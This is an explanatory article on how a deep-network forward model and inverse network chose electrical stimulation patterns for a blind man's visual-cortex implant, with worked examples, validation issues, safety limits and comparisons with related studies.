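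The ratio overstates the problem, though, because each trial provides a response on many channels. With one number per channel, the random trials would supply about 559,000 numbers, or one for every two parameters. These numbers are not independent, since nearby electrodes often record similar activity. Researchers can also limit memorisation by stopping the training early or penalising large weights, and large networks often predict well despite having more parameters than examples. The parameter count alone therefore doesn't show whether a network has overfitted, so researchers have to test it on data it has not seen.

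The most basic test uses held-out trials. It is more demanding here than in many experiments because random patterns rarely repeat, so a held-out trial will usually contain a combination of electrodes that was absent from training. But if researchers draw these trials at random from all 26 days, the training set will still contain about two hundred others from each day. The network can learn the peculiarities of a day from those trials and identify the day from its resting activity. Good results would then show that the network can predict responses on days included in its training data, but a person with a prosthesis needs it to work on new days.

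Holding out whole days is closer to that situation. Researchers would train the network on 25 days, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this until every day had served as the test. Minai and colleagues validated their models this way, leaving out each session once, and averaged the predictions of the resulting models. A stricter version would train only on earlier days and test on later ones, because a network trained on days before and after the test day can interpolate between them. If accuracy were much lower on held-out days than on held-out trials, drift would be the likely cause.

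A linear baseline shows whether the hidden layers improve the predictions. With the same 192 inputs and 96 outputs, a linear model has 18,528 parameters, about one sixty-fifth as many as the network. If it predicted new trials equally well, the interactions between electrodes would be either unimportant or too hard to learn from the available data. A second baseline would receive the resting activity but not the stimulation pattern. Because activity tends to persist, this model might score fairly well without any information about the current, so only the network's improvement over that score would reflect what it had learned about stimulation.

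Even a perfect model would make errors, and repeated trials of the same pattern give an estimate of the best possible score. Suppose the responses on a channel have a variance of 10 across all trials and a variance of 6 across repeats of a single pattern. The choice of pattern then accounts for at most 4 of the 10, or 40%. A model that used only the pattern and explained 36% of the variance would therefore reach 90% of the maximum for such a model. A model that also used pre-stimulus activity, *b*, could explain more than 40%, because some of the variation between repeats comes from differences in the cortex's state. The amount above 40% would directly measure what *b* contributes.

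UC Santa Barbara and DeepTech report no results from these checks and give no accuracy figure for the forward model. DeepTech concludes that the cortex's responses can be modelled and predicted, even though they are nonlinear and obviously change from day to day. The best support for this in the published accounts is indirect. When the researchers used the network to choose new stimulation patterns, the responses came closer to their targets than with other approaches, which would be unlikely if the network had merely memorised its training trials. However, the network could choose good patterns without predicting responses accurately, because even if it overestimated every response by half, it could still rank many patterns in the right order.

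## How predictions were turned into stimulation settings

The researchers could not solve the inverse problem by running the forward model backwards, because a hidden unit that replaces negative values with zero gives the same output for many different inputs. They could still use the model to evaluate any number of candidate patterns without stimulating the man. DeepTech's August 2026 report describes the team's two methods, a gradient-based optimizer and an inverse network.

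### The optimization problem

If *t* is the target response, the task is to find the stimulation pattern *s* that minimises

‖*f*(*s*, *b*) − *t*‖²

while keeping every current between zero and a safe maximum. The expression is the same kind of squared error that training uses. Training adjusts the network's weights and takes the currents as given, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the currents change.

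An invented example with two electrodes and two recording sites shows what this involves. Suppose each electrode has its full effect at its own site and half that effect at the other:

*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) = (*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.5*x*<sub>2</sub>, 0.5*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)

For a target of (10, 8), the right currents are (8, 4), because 8 + 2 = 10 and 4 + 4 = 8. Treating the electrodes as pixels would mean setting the currents to (10, 8), which would produce a response of (14, 13). This overshoots the target at both sites and uses 50% more total current.

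Now suppose that resting activity adds 1.5 at each site. Stimulation then has to supply only the remaining (8.5, 6.5), which takes currents of (7, 3). Each unit of current has the same effect as before. The currents change only because the target is the total activity. If the target were the increase over rest, the currents would still be (8, 4).

A busy cortex might also respond less to each unit of current. If the effect of current fell by half, producing the remaining (8.5, 6.5) would require currents of (14, 6). The same resting activity can therefore lower or raise the current needed, depending on how the cortex responds, and the forward model has to learn which from the recordings.

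Some targets cannot be matched exactly. Producing (10, 2) in the original example would require currents of (12, −4), but a current's strength cannot be negative, and this model has no other way to reduce activity at the second site. The closest allowed currents are (8.8, 0), which produce (8.8, 4.4), with a squared error of 7.2. Turning on the second electrode would make the match worse. Replacing the −4 with zero and leaving the first current at 12 would produce (12, 6), with a squared error of 20.

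### Choosing between equally good patterns

Other targets have many solutions. If a third electrode lay between the two sites and added one unit of activity to each for every unit of current, the currents (8, 4, 0), (6, 2, 3) and (4, 0, 6) would all produce exactly (10, 8), as would any weighted average of them. An array of 96 electrodes could offer far more freedom. Neurons that influence one another tend to produce only a restricted set of joint activity patterns, which neuroscientists call a low-dimensional manifold. If ten numbers were enough to describe that set (another invented figure), the researchers would have 96 currents to control ten quantities.

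A common way to choose among the solutions is to add a penalty on current:

‖*f*(*s*, *b*) − *t*‖² + λ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *s<sub>j</sub>*

The sum is the total current over all electrodes, and λ sets the penalty per unit of current. The three solutions above have totals of 12, 11 and 10, so the best pattern for a very small λ is (4, 0, 6). A larger λ also makes the predicted response match the target less closely. With only the first two electrodes and λ = 0.9, the best currents fall from (8, 4) to (7.8, 3.8), and the predicted response is 0.3 below the target at each site.

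Penalising the sum of the squared currents, rather than their total, discourages large individual currents. It selects roughly (5.2, 1.2, 4.2), which spreads the current over all three electrodes, whereas the penalty on the total turned one of them off.

UC Santa Barbara and DeepTech both report that the AI-designed patterns needed less current than the other approaches. Neither mentions a penalty on current, and the lower current does not show that the team used one. Allowing for the overlap between electrodes can also reduce the current, as the pixel comparison showed, and so can the search procedure. In the three-electrode example, a gradual search that starts with all the currents at zero ends at (5.2, 1.2, 4.2) without any penalty.

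### Improving a pattern step by step

The gradient-based optimizer starts with some stimulation pattern and asks the forward model for a prediction. It then calculates, for each electrode, how quickly the error would change if that electrode's current rose slightly. This is the same backward calculation that training uses, carried one stage further, from the weights to the inputs. The optimizer moves each current a little in the direction that reduces the error, returns any current that has crossed a limit to that limit, and repeats:

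*s* ← *s* − η ∇<sub>*s*</sub> ½‖*f*(*s*, *b*) − *t*‖²

The symbol ∇<sub>*s*</sub> stands for the list of slopes, one per electrode, and η is the step size. The factor of ½ simplifies the arithmetic without changing which pattern is best.

In the two-electrode example, the target is (10, 8) and both currents start at zero, so the prediction is too low by 10 at the first site and by 8 at the second. The first electrode contributes fully to the first site and half as much to the second, so raising its current reduces the error at a rate of 10 + 4 = 14. The rate for the second electrode is 5 + 8 = 13. A step of size 0.4 therefore gives currents of (5.6, 5.2). Later steps work the same way.

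| Step | Currents | Predicted response | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 164 |
| 1 | (5.6, 5.2) | (8.2, 8.0) | 3.24 |
| 2 | (6.32, 5.56) | (9.10, 8.72) | 1.33 |
| 10 | (7.30, 4.70) | (9.65, 8.35) | 0.24 |
| 29 | (7.91, 4.09) | (9.95, 8.05) | 0.004 |

The first step removes 98% of the error, yet it takes 29 steps to bring both currents within 0.1 of the solution. The total current is nearly right after two steps, and the remaining steps shift current from the second electrode to the first. Because the electrodes' effects overlap, each small shift changes the error very little. Larger steps speed up the search, but above a step size of about 0.89, each step overshoots by more than the last and the search never converges. A real array has many neighbouring electrodes with overlapping effects, so a search on it can also need many steps.

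The search can also get stuck when the network is nonlinear. The small network in the previous section levelled off at nine spikes once the combined effect of two electrodes passed that number. Suppose the target is seven spikes and the search starts with both electrodes fully on. The model predicts nine, and small changes in either current don't change the prediction. All the slopes are zero, so the search never moves, even though weaker currents would reach the target. Researchers often run the search from several starting patterns and keep the best result. DeepTech does not report how the *Neuron* team chose its starting patterns.

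According to DeepTech, the optimizer took about 10 to 20 seconds to produce a pattern for one target. The fluctuations that *b* measures are much faster. A cortical rhythm of ten cycles per second would go through 100 to 200 cycles before the search finished, so the pattern would suit a state that had already passed. UC Santa Barbara says the model could adjust stimulation to the brain's current state. The optimizer alone could plausibly do this for changes that last minutes or days. To follow faster changes, researchers would have to prepare patterns for a range of states in advance or use a quicker method. Neither account explains how the team handled the delay.

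### Producing a pattern in one pass

The inverse network, the quicker method, is a second function, *s* = *g*(*t*, *b*; φ), with its own weights φ. DeepTech reports that it produces a pattern in about 50 microseconds and is slightly less accurate than the optimizer. It is therefore 200,000 to 400,000 times faster. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds, which leaves ample time for the inverse network. In the time the optimizer takes to process one image, 300 to 600 more would arrive. The total delay also includes recording the resting activity and delivering the pulses, both of which take far longer than 50 microseconds.

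Training such a network on the recorded trials in reverse, with the evoked response as the input and the stimulation pattern as the correct answer, goes wrong when different patterns evoke the same response. Suppose 40 µA on electrode A alone has the same effect as 40 µA on electrode B alone. A network trained to minimise the squared error in the currents would output the average, 20 µA on each. That pattern might evoke a different response, or none if 20 µA is below both thresholds.

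Training through the forward model avoids the problem. The inverse network proposes currents, the forward model predicts what they would evoke, and the algorithm compares this prediction with the target:

*L*(φ) = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ‖*f*(*g*(*t<sub>i</sub>*, *b<sub>i</sub>*; φ), *b<sub>i</sub>*; θ) − *t<sub>i</sub>*‖²

The forward model's weights θ stay fixed, and only φ changes. Either electrode A or electrode B now counts as correct, because the loss measures the response and not the currents. This training needs no further stimulation of the patient, since the forward model can evaluate any number of proposals. The researchers can also use recorded responses as targets, so that each target is a response the cortex has produced at least once.

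Granley and Beyeler developed this approach with Lucas Relic before the experiments in Spain. In *Hybrid Neural Autoencoders for Stimulus Encoding in Visual and Other Sensory Neuroprostheses* (2022), they trained an encoder network to invert a known, fixed forward model of a patient's response. DeepTech says the *Neuron* team's second network learned to solve the reverse problem directly, but doesn't say whether the team trained it through the forward model or on reversed trials.

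The inverse network is faster than the optimizer because most of its computation happens during training. The optimizer starts over for each target, while the trained network passes the target through its layers once. The network loses some accuracy because it uses the same weights, φ, for all targets and states. A change in φ that improves the pattern for one target may worsen it for others, and training minimizes the average error.

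Current limits make the inverse harder to learn, even in the two-electrode example. When both electrodes are on, the correct currents are *x*<sub>1</sub> = (4*t*<sub>1</sub> − 2*t*<sub>2</sub>)/3 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = (4*t*<sub>2</sub> − 2*t*<sub>1</sub>)/3. For the unreachable target (10, 2), the second electrode has to be off, and the formula becomes *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0.8*t*<sub>1</sub> + 0.4*t*<sub>2</sub>. An inverse network has to learn both formulas and when to switch between them. With 96 electrodes there are up to 2<sup>96</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup>, on-off combinations, so the network can only approximate the correct rule. Engineers can recover some of the lost accuracy by refining the inverse network's pattern with a few optimizer steps.

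### Other ways to choose the currents

Both of the team's methods depend on predicting how electrodes interact. An earlier method, tested on pieces of monkey and rat retina in a dish, was designed to avoid these interactions. In *Precise control of neural activity using dynamically optimized electrical stimulation*, Shah, Phillips and colleagues (2024) stimulated the retina through each of 512 electrodes alone, at 40 current levels. They recorded how often each cell fired and stored the results in a "dictionary". Their algorithm then built an image from a rapid sequence of these single-electrode stimuli. It calculated a reconstruction of the image from the expected spikes, and at each step it chose the stimulus that would bring this reconstruction closest to the target.

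The method assumes that later stages of vision add up spikes over tens of milliseconds, so that a fast sequence looks like a single image. It also requires the stimuli to act independently, so the algorithm skipped any stimulus that would affect a recently targeted cell. Although the algorithm chose one stimulus at a time, its error was within 10% of a lower bound for any algorithm using the same dictionary. Controlling every cell separately would have reduced the error by much more, which suggests that the electrodes were a bigger limitation than the search.

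This approach would be hard to transfer to the visual cortex. In the retina, the brief, weak pulses usually triggered one spike directly, and a second electrode 200 micrometres away changed a cell's threshold by less than 5% on average. The first Elche participant's results showed that neighbouring electrodes interact in the cortex. Shah and colleagues advise testing the assumption of independence in each neural circuit before using the method.

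Patients can also help choose the settings through human-in-the-loop optimization (HILO), in which a person compares two simulated or real images and picks the one closer to a named target. These choices adjust a short list of numbers describing how the person sees phosphenes, such as their size and elongation, and an inverse network uses the list to compute the currents. For each comparison, a statistical model of the person's preferences pairs the best list so far with the one whose appeal is most uncertain. Granley, Fauvel and colleagues found in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses* that 99 of 100 simulated patients benefited, with improvements after about 20 comparisons.

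People behaved differently from the simulated patients. In *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants* (2025), Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues showed simulated prosthetic vision to 17 sighted students. Each student made 60 comparisons per condition to tune 13 numbers. In the main experiment, 16 of the 17 preferred the tuned images to those from the other encoders. But the students' choices matched those of the simulated patients only about half the time, and the final error was 0.27, compared with 0.07 in the simulations.

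HILO optimizes directly for what a person sees, unlike the *Neuron* team's optimizer. However, each comparison yields only one choice, while the array in the *Neuron* study recorded a response on 96 channels after each stimulus. Sixty comparisons might reveal stable features of someone's phosphenes, but they take too long to track a cortical state that changes within a second.

*MindSight* (Zou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a system for monkeys with about 1,280 recording channels, converts a picture directly into voltages. The researchers trained its stimulation network through two fixed routes. One simulates how current spreads through the cortex and passes the result to a decoder already trained to reconstruct pictures from the monkeys' brain activity. The other uses a simulator to predict the phosphenes. The network learns to make both outputs match the picture.

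The simulated cortex models each current as a cloud that spreads out and fades, and it adds the clouds together. It therefore omits resting activity and the interactions that a network trained on recorded responses can learn. Even so, two monkeys used the stimulation to tell shapes apart, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers switched it off. This shows that a rough model of the cortex can be good enough to distinguish a few very different shapes, but not that the model predicted the evoked activity accurately. The decoder was also trained on responses to pictures, which a blind participant cannot provide.

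*MindSight* also penalises patterns that leave too many channels inactive, which counteracts a penalty on current. Zou and colleagues added this penalty because they found that stimulation needed at least 16 channels to be effective, using the monkeys' eye movements to judge whether they had seen a phosphene. A pattern that reaches its neural target with very little current may still be a poor choice if the person sees nothing.

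### When a search finds the model's mistakes

An optimizer searches for patterns that the model predicts will work, and some of them will look good only because the model is wrong. Even a model that is right on average can be badly wrong about the selected pattern. For example, if 1,000 candidate patterns would all miss the target by 5 units, and the model's estimates of the miss had random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate would be about 1.8. The optimizer would select that pattern, and the array would then record a miss of 5.

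A gradient-based search can lead to stimulation patterns unlike those in the training data, making prediction errors more likely. If the team trained the model on strong currents through a few electrodes, for instance, the optimizer might propose weak currents through all 96. The model would still predict a response, but that prediction would be untested. Training an inverse network through the forward model carries the same risk, because the loss rewards any proposal that the forward model predicts will work, even if the prediction is wrong.

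Researchers can reduce the risk by restricting the search to currents and numbers of electrodes similar to those in the training trials. They can also train several forward models from different random starting weights and reject patterns on which the predictions disagree. Neither precaution would reveal an error that all the models share, so researchers still have to deliver the pattern and record the response. When Shah and colleagues did this in rat retina, the images they reconstructed from the recorded responses were less accurate than those reconstructed from the dictionary's predictions. They suspected that the tissue had changed since calibration, that the stimuli had not acted independently, or both.

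In the HILO experiment, Schoinas and colleagues gave 17 participants phosphene settings outside the range used to train the encoder. Fourteen still preferred the tuned images, but the average odds of choosing a tuned image over one from a simple pixel-style encoder were about 7 to 1, down from about 800 to 1.

### Current limits outside the network

Excessive current can damage tissue, so limits on current have to hold for any pattern a network proposes, including one based on a faulty recording. *Fuzzing the brain* (Downing, Peng and colleagues, 2025), by members of Beyeler's laboratory and other computer scientists at Santa Barbara, sets out such limits. For a simulated 96-channel cortical array, it allows at most 20.4 nanocoulombs of charge per electrode, a total current of 3.6 milliamperes and 30 active electrodes at once. These limits are consistent with one another, since 30 electrodes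 at 120 microamperes add up to 3.6 milliamperes, and 120 microamperes flowing for 0.17 milliseconds delivers 20.4 nanocoulombs. UC Santa Barbara and DeepTech do not give the limits used in the *Neuron* study.

A pattern can meet one of these limits and break another. Sixty electrodes at 50 µA use only 3 milliamperes in total, but sixty is twice the allowed number of electrodes. A gradient-based optimizer can easily cap each current after every step. Limiting the number of active electrodes is harder, because the count jumps by one whenever an electrode turns on and stays constant otherwise, so it has no useful slope for the optimizer to follow. Engineers may have to decide which electrodes to leave on and then optimize their currents again.

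Encoders need limits on their output even when they are trained with penalties, because a penalty lowers current on average over the training data but still allows a dangerous pattern on an unusual input. Downing and colleagues tested trained encoders by fuzzing, a software testing technique that feeds a program altered inputs to find rare failures. They rotated, blurred, brightened and otherwise changed images, ran them through the encoders, and recorded every output that broke a limit. They then made further changes to the images that produced new kinds of output. Two versions of a cortical encoder were trained to account for or avoid stimulating neighbouring electrodes together. Both activated too many electrodes less often than the original did, but still produced some unsafe outputs. In a retinal encoder, a penalty on pulse duration reduced violations of the charge limit but increased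 violations of the limit on total current.

Clinical devices usually have separate safeguards in their hardware or built-in software that clip, rescale or drop unsafe stimuli. These protect the patient, but they also change the pattern after the network has selected it. In the two-electrode example, suppose neither current may exceed 6. Clipping the solution (8, 4) gives (6, 4) and a response of (8, 7). An optimizer that included the limit would return (6, 5.6), using the second electrode to make up some of the loss, and the response would be (8.8, 8.6). The squared error would be 1.8 instead of 5. It is therefore better to apply the limits twice, in the search for a good pattern and in a separate safeguard that checks every pattern before delivery. The Brain and the Chip's October 2026 programme lists a poster by Marta Gea Ponce on one such safeguard, a hardware-enforced safety envelope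 for intracortical stimulation.

Limits on single patterns do not cover harm that builds up over time. In the mouse experiment that led to seizure-like events, neural responses to 25 Hz stimulation grew larger and lasted longer with each session, as Kozai reports in *Hyperexcitability at 25 Hz* (2026). An array that records every response could detect this trend, because the responses would increasingly exceed the forward model's predictions. But if researchers kept retraining the model to follow drift, its predictions would rise with the responses and the gap would disappear, so they would need to keep an early version of the model for comparison.

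## Whether the chosen patterns produced the intended activity

The optimizer and the inverse network computed stimulation patterns for target responses that the researchers chose. To check whether a pattern worked, the researchers had to deliver it to the man's cortex and compare the recorded response with the target.

On a single channel, the miss has two parts:

*r* − *t* = (*r* − *r̂*) + (*r̂* − *t*)

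The difference between the target and the recorded response has two parts, the error in the forward model's prediction and the gap that the search left between the prediction and the target. Suppose the target is 10 spikes, the model predicts 9.5 and the array records 7. The response is 3 spikes too low. The search accounts for 0.5 of that, and the model's error accounts for the other 2.5, which a longer search could not recover.

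Chance variation also keeps the score from reaching zero. Over many repeats of one pattern, the average squared miss equals the squared distance between the average response and the target, plus the variance of the responses. If a pattern evokes 8 spikes on average with a variance of 2 (also invented numbers), its average squared miss for a target of 8 is 2. A pattern that averages 5 spikes with the same variance scores 9 + 2 = 11 for that target. Researchers need repeated trials to tell how much of a miss comes from an average response that is off target and how much comes from variation between trials.

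### A harder test than predicting stored trials

A network can predict stored trials well without being useful for choosing currents. If it had learned only that active channels stay active, it would predict the same response to every pattern, and the optimizer would have no gradient to follow. The control test also has to come after training, so any drift in between worsens the model's results.

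The chosen patterns may also differ from the random ones that made up most of the training set. An experiment with images instead of electrodes shows how much this can matter. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used an image-recognition network to control neurons in V4 of monkeys. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* describes how they showed the same images to the animals and the network, and matched recorded neurons to units in the network, 5 to 40 neurons at a time. They then used the network to create images meant to drive a chosen neuron beyond its usual range. On average, these images made the neurons about 40% more active than natural images did. In a more difficult test, they tried to excite one neuron while keeping its neighbours' activity low, and this worked for most of the neurons tested.

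The network's predictions were about 54% accurate for these synthetic images, compared with nearly 90% for natural ones. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* (Ren and Bashivan, 2024) examined the gap in recordings from three macaques. For natural images, a model based on ResNet-50 predicted responses well (with a correlation above 0.6) at 85% of the recording sites. For synthetic images, the correlation was above 0.6 at only 38% of the sites and below 0.4 at another 40%. Fitting the model to the synthetic images improved its predictions for those, but almost none of that ability carried over to natural images.

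These percentages do not transfer to an implant, because the images reached V4 through working eyes. But they show that a model's good score on one kind of stimulus is weak evidence of how well it will predict responses to stimuli designed by an algorithm, and that control can succeed even when prediction is mediocre. Control is what matters for a prosthesis, so the *Neuron* team's test in the participant is more informative than any score on held-out trials.

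### The results

According to the abstract of the study's preprint, *Deep Learning–Based Control of Electrically Evoked Activity in Human Visual Cortex*, the team's optimizer and inverse network "significantly outperformed conventional methods" in controlling neural activity. They also needed lower currents and evoked more stable percepts. DeepTech describes the study as the first to show, in an awake person's visual cortex, that a deep-learning model can adapt stimulation to the state of the brain.

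None of these public accounts states how much closer the responses came to their targets, how much current the methods saved, or how many targets and trials the comparison included. "Significantly" normally means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. With enough trials, even a difference too small to help a patient can be significant.

It is also unclear whether "more stable percepts" means that the man saw a phosphene on a larger share of trials or that his descriptions varied less from one trial to the next. Either would be encouraging, because the methods targeted neural activity rather than anything he reported. One might have expected lower current to make phosphenes less reliable, since a weak stimulus is more likely to fall below the threshold for seeing anything.

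### What a fair comparison requires

How impressive the result is depends on the "conventional methods" used for comparison, which neither the preprint's abstract nor the universities describe. DeepTech says that researchers have usually tested electrodes one at a time and calibrated them from the patient's answers. Beating patterns assembled that way would show that interactions between electrodes or changes in the cortex matter, but not that the task needs a deep network.

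A fair comparison would give every method the same targets, current limits and training recordings. The researchers would mix the methods' trials at random within each session so that drift affected them all equally, and the participant would not know which method had produced each pattern.

A demanding test is to compare the deep network with a method that uses no network. For each target, a computer searches the thousands of recorded trials for the closest response, and the implant delivers that trial's pattern again. The repeat would usually match the target less well than the original did, because part of the original match was luck. If the deep network did no better than this method, its ability to predict responses to new patterns would have added nothing. Other useful comparisons are with a linear model and with a version of the network that does not use resting activity. In the monkey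 experiments, Minai and colleagues' full system did better than methods that did not use the state before stimulation or were not updated during the experiment.

The reported gains in accuracy and current may also be one advantage rather than two, because ignoring the overlap between electrodes both wastes current and overshoots the target. Researchers could check this by scaling down the conventional patterns until their total current matched the network's, then comparing the responses again. If most of the advantage disappeared, the network had mainly learned how strongly to stimulate. If it remained, the network's choice of electrodes was also better.

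Even lower currents alone would be useful, because they reduce the risk of damaging tissue and excite fewer cells far from the electrode. They matter more as implants gain electrodes. Grani and colleagues cite an estimate that reading slowly and moving through complex surroundings would take at least 625 electrodes. At the first Elche participant's average threshold of 66.8 µA, using that many at once would take about 42 milliamperes. The battery also has to last at least a day, and analysing brain signals in real time uses additional power. The power saved on stimulation could run some of that analysis.

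### Which responses the cortex can produce

Stimulation cannot produce some target responses, however well a method chooses the currents. According to the abstract of the *Neuron* article, the achievable responses lie on the cortex's own low-dimensional manifold, the restricted set of joint activity patterns that its neurons produce.

A small invented example has three recording channels. The cells near the middle channel receive input from the cells on both sides, so the middle channel's extra spikes always equal the sum of the other two. Every possible response then has the form

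(*u*, *u* + *v*, *v*)

Two numbers, *u* and *v*, describe all three channels, so the possible responses form a flat sheet when plotted in three-dimensional space. This sheet is the manifold. The target (6, 10, 4) lies on it, with *u* = 6 and *v* = 4. The target (6, 2, 4) does not, because its middle channel is quiet while the other two are active. The closest possible response to that target is about (3.3, 4.7, 1.3), with a squared error of about 21.

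The obstacle here is how the cells are connected, whereas some targets in the previous section were unreachable because a current's strength cannot be negative. More electrodes would help only if they reached cells that could quiet the middle channel separately.

Real responses scatter around a manifold because each channel also varies independently. The shared factors that Minai and colleagues used to align their sessions come from a statistical model, factor analysis, that allows for this scatter:

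*x* = Λ*z* + *μ* + noise

Here *x* lists the spike counts on all usable electrodes and *μ* lists their averages. The short list *z* contains the shared factors, and the table Λ gives the effect of each factor on each electrode. In the three-channel example, *z* would be (*u*, *v*). The factors describe activity that the cortex produces without stimulation. The researchers set their targets as values of selected factors rather than as a spike count for each electrode. This rules out combinations of channel activity that the factors never produce, but a target value can still be more extreme than the current can evoke.

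For a prosthesis, the finding means that an engineer cannot draw a letter on the electrode grid and expect the cortex to reproduce it as a pattern of active and inactive channels. Targets have to come from responses the array has already recorded, or from the nearest points on the manifold. The choice of targets also affects how the control results should be interpreted, because a good method could succeed with targets on the manifold, but any method would leave a large error with arbitrary ones. UC Santa Barbara and DeepTech do not report how the team selected its targets.

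It is unclear how much this restriction would limit vision. A prosthesis would lose little if sight normally uses the same joint patterns, but recordings from a blind man's cortex could not show which patterns a seeing cortex would use.

### What "closed the loop" means

UC Santa Barbara says in its headline that AI "closed the loop" on a vision implant. The university contrasts this with open-loop implants, which send predetermined patterns regardless of what the brain is doing. *Mind Control as a Guide for the Mind* (2016) similarly defines closed-loop control as control that involves feedback about internal neural states. Measuring resting activity and choosing a pattern to suit it meets that definition.

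Engineers often use the term for something more specific, in which a system measures the result of its action, compares it with the target and corrects the next action. The two arrangements can be written as

*s* = *g*(*t*, *b*)

*s*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *s<sub>k</sub>* + *K*(*t* − *r<sub>k</sub>*)

In the first, the system measures the state *b*, then chooses and delivers a pattern, without using the response to adjust the next stimulus. In the second, the system uses the response *r<sub>k</sub>* to one stimulus to correct the next, and *K* sets the size of the correction.

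Suppose the model predicts one spike per unit of current, but the cortex now produces only 0.8. For a target of 10 spikes, the first system delivers 10 units and gets 8 spikes. It repeats this error whenever the resting activity looks the same. The second system, with *K* = 1, raises the current to 12 and gets 9.6 spikes, then to 12.4 and gets 9.92. This correction doesn't depend on why the response was weak. It cannot remove random variation that changes from trial to trial, and in this example, a *K* above 2.5 would make the error larger with each correction.

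Grani and colleagues proposed two procedures for cortical implants. In the first, the system uses feedback to find a threshold. It delivers a current, records for up to a second, and raises the current by a fixed step if the recording shows no sign of perception. In the second, the system waits for a favourable phase of the cortex's slow rhythm before it stimulates. The group tested the phase estimate on signals from a blind volunteer's visual cortex and found an error of about 20 degrees either way, or less than 6 milliseconds in a rhythm of 10 cycles per second. Because the favourable phase recurs only about every 100 milliseconds, waiting for it would limit a prosthesis to about ten images a second.

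A computer simulation suggests that continuous feedback could make stimulation more accurate. *Toward Reliable Visual Prosthetic Stimulation Under Highly Variable Spontaneous Activity*, a Newcastle University poster for the 2026 FENS neuroscience meeting, compared open-loop stimulation with several standard feedback controllers in a large model of V1 whose cells responded to light. One of them, the PID controller, reacts to the present error, its running total and its rate of change. All the controllers followed the target more closely than open-loop stimulation did, with faster and less variable responses, and they differed little from one another.

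The comparison set feedback against stimulation that did not account for the cortex's state, so it does not show how much feedback would improve on the *Neuron* team's method. Simulated light also avoids the electrical artefacts that can hide the brain's response while current flows.

The *Neuron* study does not appear to have used the response to one stimulation pattern to correct the next. The preprint's abstract describes stimulation settings adapted to resting-state data, and neither it nor the accounts from UC Santa Barbara and DeepTech describe such feedback.

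The study also had a slower loop, in which recorded responses trained the network that chose later patterns. Kar used "closed loop" in a similar sense for the MIT work, and *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* uses it for the whole cycle of training a network on neural data, using the network to design stimuli and testing them on real neurons. The university's phrase is defensible in this sense too, but readers could easily take it to mean that the implant corrected itself as responses arrived.

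Universidad Miguel Hernández's *New Science Advances paper brings us closer to restoring sight* says that the implant in an earlier study from the Elche group adapts to the brain's responses in real time. The two kinds of adaptation can work together, as they did in Minai and colleagues' experiment. Beyeler (2025) has a broader aim in *Bionic Vision as Neuroadaptive XR*, which proposes that the brain and the device should adapt to each other.

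### Model-guided stimulation in monkeys

Researchers at EPFL in Lausanne and their Dutch colleagues tested model-guided stimulation by its effect on behaviour (Mehrer, Lonnqvist et al., 2025, *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*). They worked with two sighted macaques that had Utah arrays in the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area that responds to complex objects. On each trial, a monkey saw an image for 200 ms and then chose which of two others the image resembled more. The image came from a series of seven that changed gradually from one choice to the other. On half of the trials, a single electrode delivered 50 µA for 200 ms.

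Before the experiment, the researchers simulated it in a network whose units are arranged on a sheet, like the cortex. They used the simulation to look for the electrode and image series with which stimulation should shift the choices most. The network used a formula for the effect of current, in which the effect fades with distance and spreads farther at higher currents. The *Neuron* team's forward model instead learned the effect from recorded responses.

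In the first experiment, the predicted shifts in choices correlated with the real ones at 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other, but stimulation did not shift choices significantly overall. In the second experiment, which had more electrodes to choose from, the overall shift was significant (*p* = 0.043), but its correlation with the predictions was only 0.09. The second experiment used one monkey because the signals from the other's implant had deteriorated.

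The model therefore ranked the effects correctly in one experiment and found settings with a reliable effect in the other, but it did not do both in either experiment. Mehrer and colleagues also did not test randomly chosen electrodes and images for comparison, so the shift in the second experiment might not have depended on the model. The *Neuron* study included competing methods and used its array to check whether the intended activity occurred.

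The monkeys were also looking at real images, so the stimulation only had to bias their perception, whereas in a blind person it has to produce all of it. EPFL's *AI brings object-level vision prosthetics closer to reality* acknowledges that the researchers cannot yet create the perception of an object from nothing.

### One man and one temporary array

All the control results in the *Neuron* study come from one participant. A significant difference across his trials suggests that the advantage would recur if he were tested again under similar conditions, but it gives almost no information about how many other people would benefit. Even if the method worked in only half of all patients, a study of one patient would succeed half the time.

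The trained network is also specific to his cortex and the position of his array. Another patient would need new recordings, which took 26 experimental days in his case. Cortical responses might be easier or harder to predict in someone with a different cause of blindness or an array a few millimetres away. Beyeler's view that a prosthesis must learn how an individual brain responds implies that the method would need to be tested again in each new person.

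Surgeons removed the array after six months, so the team cannot use the same implant to test a stronger competing method or see whether the network still works a year later. DeepTech notes that the safety and stability of long-term implantation remain unknown. The first Elche participant had the same type of array, and her case offers some reassurance about removal. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* reports that her array was removed without infection, bleeding or injury to the cortex.

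Few people have implants that researchers could use to repeat the experiment. Only three people have received the wireless cortical device that Laws describes, after almost thirty years of development. A direct replication would need an implant that can both stimulate the cortex and record its responses, and a participant willing to spend weeks providing the training data.

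## From recorded activity to what the participant saw

A stimulation pattern can reproduce its target response exactly and still show the man nothing useful, because the forward model and its inverse deal only with neural activity. To choose currents for the sake of what he sees, researchers need another function, *h*, that leads from the evoked response *r* to the reported percept *y*:

*y* = *h*(*r*)

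The researchers looked for this link by comparing the man's reports with the recordings.

### What he reported

The man told the researchers whether he had seen a phosphene. In some experiments he also described features such as its shape, size, brightness and colour, according to UC Santa Barbara. The activity the array recorded after stimulation predicted these reports, including the four features, better than the stimulation settings did. The university gives no accuracy figure for either prediction.

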